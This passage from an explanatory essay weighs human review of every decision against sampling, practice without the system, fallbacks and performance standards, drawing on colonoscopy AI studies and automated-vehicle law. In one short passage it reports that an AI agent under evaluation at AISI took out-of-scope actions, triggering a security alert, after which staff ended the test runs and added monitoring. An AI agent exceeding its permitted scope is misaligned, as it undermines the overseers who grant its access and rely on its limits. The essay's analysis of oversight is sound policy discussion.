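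Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4% in examinations done without AI. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and detection rates fell for most of them.

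The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall in detection. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. The fall was also steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates, as one would expect if luck had raised some of those rates.

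*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, therefore classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. The review also compares the loss with the gains in two randomised trials, where this kind of software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the Polish fall of 6 points is real and the software adds 9, patients as a whole still gain once doctors use it in more than 40% of examinations. The lost skill matters most when the software fails or a hospital wants to stop using it.

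*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that looked at that situation directly. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

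| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced doctors did significantly better while they had it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they kept no significant gain once it was removed.

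Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured them, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might then be a habit, such as waiting for the software to mark the screen, that wears off when doctors work alone again. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

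The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The newer doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. But Okumura and colleagues, whose three-year study the Norwegian paper cites, also found that doctors' unassisted detection rates held up after the software arrived.

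Both the Polish and the Norwegian doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A reviewer who only approves finished decisions does much less of the original work. Bainbridge's worry is about that kind of reviewer, so the colonoscopy studies don't test it.

### Keeping the ability without reviewing every case

#### Sampling

A person can check a random sample of decisions. In the benefits office with 100,000 decisions a year, approving every case at five minutes each took 8,333 hours. Deciding one case in fifty from scratch, at 15 minutes each, would take 500 hours. Staff would work without seeing the software's answer, so they couldn't simply agree with it, and a senior colleague would look at the cases where their answers differ from the software's.

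If staff review one decision in fifty, a fault will have affected about 150 people by the time there is a 95% chance that staff have reviewed at least one of those cases. The number is the same whether the fault affects one decision in ten and shows up within days, or one in a hundred and takes weeks. If staff recognise only 60% of the mistakes they see, the number rises to about 250. An office that can repay 250 people with interest might accept this, but a hospital could not accept 250 wrong operations.

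Sampling also adds far fewer errors than full review. If a reviewer from the worked example checked one decision in fifty, review would add 348 errors per million instead of 17,400. Even if sampling stopped the novel failure only 20% of the time, it would be worthwhile once the failure caused more than 17,400 units of harm. The threshold for full review is 580,000.

The evidence for sampling is mostly indirect. Gaube and colleagues recommend this kind of systemic oversight but did not test it. A better argument comes from a case Sánchez discusses, a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Staff who used the system every day had not detected the problem. Clinicians can spot an alert that is plainly wrong for the patient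 in front of them, but detecting a gradual decline requires someone to tally the results.

#### Practice without the system

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that wasn't possible. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that institutions require similar practice for professionals who work with AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. It also proposes a legal test of whether reviewers can demonstrate the ability to override the system.

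This is sensible, but nobody has tested how much practice is enough. In the Norwegian trial, doctors who returned to unassisted work did about as well as before, which is encouraging, but the trial did not compare different amounts of practice. Practising without AI on real cases would also mean missing some adenomas. In the larger of the two gains that Sánchez reports, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a clinic that turned the software off for 100 patients would expect to find adenomas in about 14 fewer of them.

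Simulators avoid that drawback, and trainers can use them to stage rare events that trainees don't expect. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so for those, trainers can only teach general ways of diagnosing problems.

#### Authority to stop the system

Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers need both to understand when to act and to have the control to do so. AISI's response is a good example of that control. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert, and within an hour they had ended every test run and isolated the machines. They could do this without approving each action beforehand.

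In response, AISI is tightening its control of internet access and introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. It also admits that, as models became more capable, it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open access.

Authority to stop a system is of little use if the system fails faster than a person can respond. Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown works where operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure takes only seconds, she thought the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build such a process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable. A person has time to stop software that refuses benefits, but its operators also need something to replace it with.

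#### A fallback that still works

Britain was able to abandon its algorithm for exam grades within days in 2020 because schools had already sent in their teachers' assessments. If teachers had needed to start from nothing, students would have waited much longer for their university places. The evidence on fallbacks consists mainly of individual cases like this one.

A fallback costs money even in years when nobody uses it. Deciding all 100,000 benefit cases by hand would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff. An office that kept three could handle only about a fifth of the cases during a breakdown, so it would have to know in advance which ones were most urgent. It would also need records and screens that work without the failed software. Bainbridge noted that operators who have learned to rely on computer displays may struggle if they lose those displays in an emergency.

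The staff who decide the cases in the random sample could form the core of this team. They would practise on real cases, keep a running comparison between the software and people, and be ready to take over the most urgent work. Nobody has tested this arrangement against review of every case, so the argument for it relies on the arithmetic. It also doesn't protect the first person a new failure hurts. Where one mistake could kill someone and there is time to check, a skilled reviewer for every case may therefore still be worth the extra errors.

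## Performance standards in place of prescribed human involvement

A law that requires a human reviewer for every case dictates how firms must prevent mistakes. A legislature could instead set a maximum error rate and let each firm meet it with reviewers, better software or both. Firms could then drop reviewers who add errors and would have a reason to keep those who prevent them. The main difficulty is checking whether a firm has met the target.

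### Three ways to regulate

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, sorts regulation into three types. A prescriptive rule specifies what a firm must do, while a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks, plan its safeguards and keep records showing that it follows the plan.

A regulator who wants safe cooked chicken could fix the oven temperature, limit the share of packets in which inspectors may find salmonella, or make the factory work out where contamination could happen and how to prevent it. The same choice exists for AI:

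| Type of rule | Benefits software | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | An employee approves each refusal | A licensed driver stays in the cab |
| Performance | At most 2% of refusals may be wrong | Crashes per million miles stay under a limit |
| Management-based | The agency lists how the software could fail, plans for it and lets auditors check | The company writes a safety case and keeps it up to date |

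Coglianese and Lazer think prescription is best where firms are alike and one method works for all of them. Performance standards require results that government can measure cheaply. Management-based rules suit the remaining cases, where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

Human-in-the-loop rules prescribe human involvement even though the systems they cover differ. A reviewer who cuts errors by a third when a system is wrong 10% of the time can nearly double them when the system is wrong 2% of the time.

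Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mixes all three types. The requirements for a stop button and for a second person to confirm a biometric match are prescriptive. The duty to match oversight to a system's risks and setting is management-based, because the provider works out what that means. The requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" is a loose performance standard with no number attached. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) point out in *Performance-Based Regulation* that results can be specified loosely or tightly. "Drive safely" and a maximum crash rate both specify results, but an inspector can measure compliance only with the crash rate.

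*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* gives another reason to doubt that requiring a human reviewer is enough. It sorts the ways such arrangements fail into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. A rule about the reviewer's competence mainly addresses failures by the person. A performance standard would cover all five groups, since a wrong refusal counts against the firm whatever caused it.

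### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that judgement. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

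This is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The Act doesn't express the standard as a number.

Whether a person has to be in the vehicle depends on what its software can do. Some vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", someone fit to drive who can take over when the vehicle asks. Others will need nobody on board, but a licensed operator must look after them. California's AB 316, by contrast, would have required an operator in every heavy autonomous vehicle, whatever its software could do.

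The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. While the software drives, the user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. If the vehicle asks the user to take over, that protection ends after a set time. The company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds important information, and the individual it has named as responsible for that information can also commit an offence. These rules make it harder to use the person in the driver's seat as a moral crumple zone, though a user who has been reading for an hour may still struggle to take over in time.

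In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Under the central principle of the January draft, reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the software must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver"; Britain uses nearly the same wording.

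Most of the text, however, concerns how manufacturers manage safety. According to UN News (2026), they must have an audited safety management system covering the software's whole life, show that their tests and simulations are credible, monitor vehicles on the road and record safety data. They set out their argument for safety in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft took this approach instead of setting a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

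In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Warwick researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes "uniform performance requirements". The phrase describes the rules' goal better than their method, which is mainly management-based. That method is sensible if nobody can yet measure the result well, but it makes safety depend on how thorough the auditors are.

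The quality of auditing also matters across borders. The forum adopted identical rules under two older treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a lenient regulator in one country could let a weak system into the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Its members start a national process after the vote, and NHTSA (2026) says a country that decides it can't adopt the rules has to explain why. The forum's officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

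### American policy

American vehicle law has favoured results since the 1966 Safety Act, which, according to NHTSA, required the government to set minimum standards for vehicle performance. But the standards that followed assumed a human driver, and some require equipment that only a driver would use. They therefore contain what are in effect human-presence rules, although they were not written as such.

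In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no person will ever drive, and it is considering the same for mirrors. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to keep the performance requirements and "get rid of the design-restricting elements" (Bloomberg News, *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). A driverless car would still have to stop within the required distance. Earlier in the year the agency granted its first exemption for commercial robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

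The United States has no federal standard for how well automated driving software drives. The Department of Transportation promised one in the national strategy it released on 3 September 2026. The strategy is not binding, and Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, calls it largely a roadmap. Separate operating rules for driverless trucks are also still being prepared. States keep their power over licensing and traffic law, so the strategy doesn't stop California from requiring safety drivers during testing.

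The Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, describes the driving standard as a set of "behavioral competencies", each with an objective and repeatable test. It scheduled the first request for comments for October 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published it by early December. Morrison wants the final rule before the president's term ends in January 2029. Progress has been slow. NHTSA asked much the same question, how to define and measure the safety of automated driving, in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

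Unlike the UN rules, the American plan is meant to let manufacturers, in Morrison's words, "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. This suits a country where carmakers certify their own vehicles, because a company can run a test itself but needs someone else to judge whether its safety case is convincing. But a fixed test covers only the situations its designers chose.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

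Suppose a car has a small chance p of causing a death in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles with no deaths is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its true death rate is probably below 3/n, the 95% upper limit. The same rule gave the limit of 3 in 10,000 for the benefits software that never confused two people with the same name.

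In 2024 about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. The required distance grows as human drivers improve. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 put the rate at about 1.1, which raises the distance to about 270 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, using the 2013 rate of 1.09, and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

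One death makes the trial much longer, even if it was another driver's fault:

| Deaths during the trial | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 270 million |
| 1 | 430 million |
| 2 | 570 million |
| 3 | 700 million |

Driverless cars that are safer than human drivers could easily fail a test that required 270 million miles without a death. They would have only a 23% chance of passing if they were half as deadly as human drivers, and a 74% chance if they were 90% less deadly.

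Meeting Britain's standard is even harder to prove. If careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, the distance needed to prove it doubles to about 545 million miles. There is no agreed death rate for careful drivers, so the regulator has to estimate the target before anyone can show that a vehicle meets it. Manufacturers also update their software, and strictly speaking the miles driven by an old version don't count for the new one.

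Regulators can instead count injuries, which are more frequent than deaths. Human drivers cause 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is lower. A small company could drive that far, though California's 500,000 miles fall short of it. A car that causes few injuries might still cause too many deaths, for instance if it fails rarely but at high speed.

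Software that decides claims is much easier to test, because errors are more common and each case takes minutes. A random sample of 2,000 cases would almost certainly be enough to show that a system with a 1% error rate is wrong less than 2% of the time. But testers must know the right answer to each case, which is possible for a benefit claim with clear rules and nearly impossible for a loan refusal or a decision to detain a defendant. Performance standards are therefore weakest for loan and detention decisions, where it is also hardest to show that a human reviewer helps.

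### Passing the test and failing on the road

A self-driving fleet can have a good crash record and still behave badly. According to Bloomberg, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. In July NHTSA called on developers to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. Blocking a fire engine isn't a crash, so it wouldn't count toward a limit on crashes per mile. NHTSA can add a test for each such failure, but usually only after somebody has seen it.

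Companies can also cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring emissions on the road, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The standard was sound, but regulators tested the cars in conditions that the software could recognise.

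A vendor of benefits software could do something similar by training the software on the test cases. A regulator can make this harder by keeping the cases secret or drawing them at random from real decisions after the software goes into use.

An organization can game a performance standard without cheating. Suppose an office is allowed to get at most 2% of its refusals wrong, but 500 of its 10,000 refusals, or 5%, are wrong. If it encourages 15,000 people who obviously don't qualify to apply, and refuses them all, its error rate falls to 2% while the same 500 people go without their money. A robotaxi company could likewise lower its crash rate by adding miles on quiet streets at night. To prevent this, the regulator has to compare similar cases, for example by setting separate limits for each type of road.

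### Who can afford the proof

Testing is a fixed cost, while the cost of human review rises with the number of decisions, so testing favours large firms more than review does. If two specialists paid $60 an hour each spend 15 minutes deciding each of the 2,000 test cases, the test costs $60,000. A firm that makes 10,000 decisions a year pays $6 per decision, more than the $5 it would cost to review each one for five minutes. A firm that makes 10 million pays less than a cent per decision. Testing is cheaper than review only above 12,000 decisions, and a new test after each major update would raise that figure.

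The advantage is far greater for driverless cars. If regulators demanded 270 million miles of driving before allowing any commercial service, only a company with a very rich owner could enter the market, and the first to qualify would face little competition for years. Such a rule sounds neutral, but it could protect the leading technology company as effectively as a human-presence rule protects drivers.

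A public test set would reduce the problem for decision software, since the specialists would decide each case only once for all vendors. For vehicles, a regulator could let companies start with a small fleet and expand it as the evidence grows. The public would bear some risk during the trial, which is a reason to keep an operator on board for part of it.

Large incumbents can resist tight performance standards as well, as the fight over FMVSS 127 showed.

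### A target doesn't answer to anyone

New Zealand's 1991 building law replaced many detailed requirements with required results. The code required roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and let builders choose how. Many used new kinds of cladding over untreated timber, which rotted when water got in. A 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers study estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. By then many of the builders had closed their companies, and owners sued the local councils that had inspected the houses.

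The code rightly required walls to keep out water, but inspectors couldn't see the failure until years later, when too few of the people who caused it were still there to pay. A performance standard needs a responsible party who will still exist when the result becomes known.

Even when everyone meets a performance standard, some people will have grievances. The woman whose old salary counted against her still needs reasons and someone who can change the decision. The three proposals below combine measured results with human involvement but differ in how much they offer her.

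#### Evidence and public approval first

Green would make what he calls institutional oversight the main safeguard, in place of human oversight of single decisions. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in a written report. It couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report.

The report first has to show that the use isn't one that should be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, which depends on transparency and rigorous tests:

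| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must show by experiment that people can oversee that algorithm and that the combination improves decisions. Green accepts that too much human involvement could make the results worse when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion.

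This would have put pressure on Robodebt before the first demand for money went out. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way wasn't consistent with the law, and a duty to defend the method in public might have brought that advice out in time. Whether it would have protected the Dutch parents is less clear, because Dutch politicians wanted strict enforcement after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, and the public might well have approved.

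The proposal also has a drawback when the algorithm makes fewer errors than staff. If staff wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims and the software would refuse 3%, each year of review leaves 300 more people wrongly refused for every 10,000 valid claims. Green's case for keeping people where discretion matters also rests partly on the premise that algorithms follow fixed rules, which is truer of risk scores than of current AI.

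The proposal holds agency leaders accountable by making them sign a justification that critics can later hold against them, rather than letting them blame a caseworker. It does little for claimants once a system is approved, so they would still need a right of appeal. It applies only to government, not to banks or employers.

#### Proof that the reviewer helps

A law could keep the requirement for human review but make the firm show that it works. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which would be a suitable measure. They describe reviewers taking over from a failed system, catching its errors, or, more ambitiously, working with the machine to do better than either could alone. Legislators would have to specify which of these they want. Requiring that last goal is too strict for most purposes, because many useful reviewers would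 fail.

Testing whether a reviewer catches errors takes little work, because only the overrides need checking. The firm could give each overridden case to specialists who don't know which answer came from the machine, and count how often the reviewer was right. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs, about 69% of the overrides are right. Around 45 overrides would then give an 80% chance of showing that review removes more errors than it adds, and the reviewer would make that many in about 500 cases. If an update cut the system's error rate to 2%, most overrides would be wrong, and repeating the test would show it.

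The test result doesn't show whether a person should have the job for another reason, such as spotting a rare new failure or hearing a claimant's story. Unless lawmakers exempted these roles by name, the test would remove them.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that when a person answers questions at many points in a process, it is easier to see how the decision came about but harder to say whether the person or the machine was responsible. An accurate arrangement could therefore make it hard to assign blame. Holding the organisation responsible for the joint result avoids having to divide the blame between the person and the machine.

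#### Review that ends at a measured threshold

The third possibility is to require a person at first and let the requirement lapse once the system has met a threshold set in advance. California's rules for heavy vehicles work this way, though the threshold is mostly a number of miles driven. NHTSA (2024) proposed a similar voluntary national programme, with one step for vehicles that need a person as a fallback and another for vehicles that don't.

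For decision software, the review period can produce the evidence. Suppose staff decide 500 random cases without seeing the software's answers, and specialists settle the cases where the two disagree. If the software is wrong in 15 or fewer, its true error rate is probably below 4.8%, the rate below which the reviewer in the example is no longer useful. Software with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 19 times out of 20. Staff could then move to checking samples. They would return to full review after a major update or if the samples showed more errors.

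The threshold must be one that a good system can meet within a few years. A threshold based on deaths per mile would in practice make the temporary rule permanent.

When a system meets the performance standard, only the human review of each case should lapse. Whatever the error rate, people should keep the right to appeal and a named official should still have to defend the system, because even a very accurate system will wrong some people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this principle by holding a company responsible for the driving when nobody inside the vehicle is in charge.
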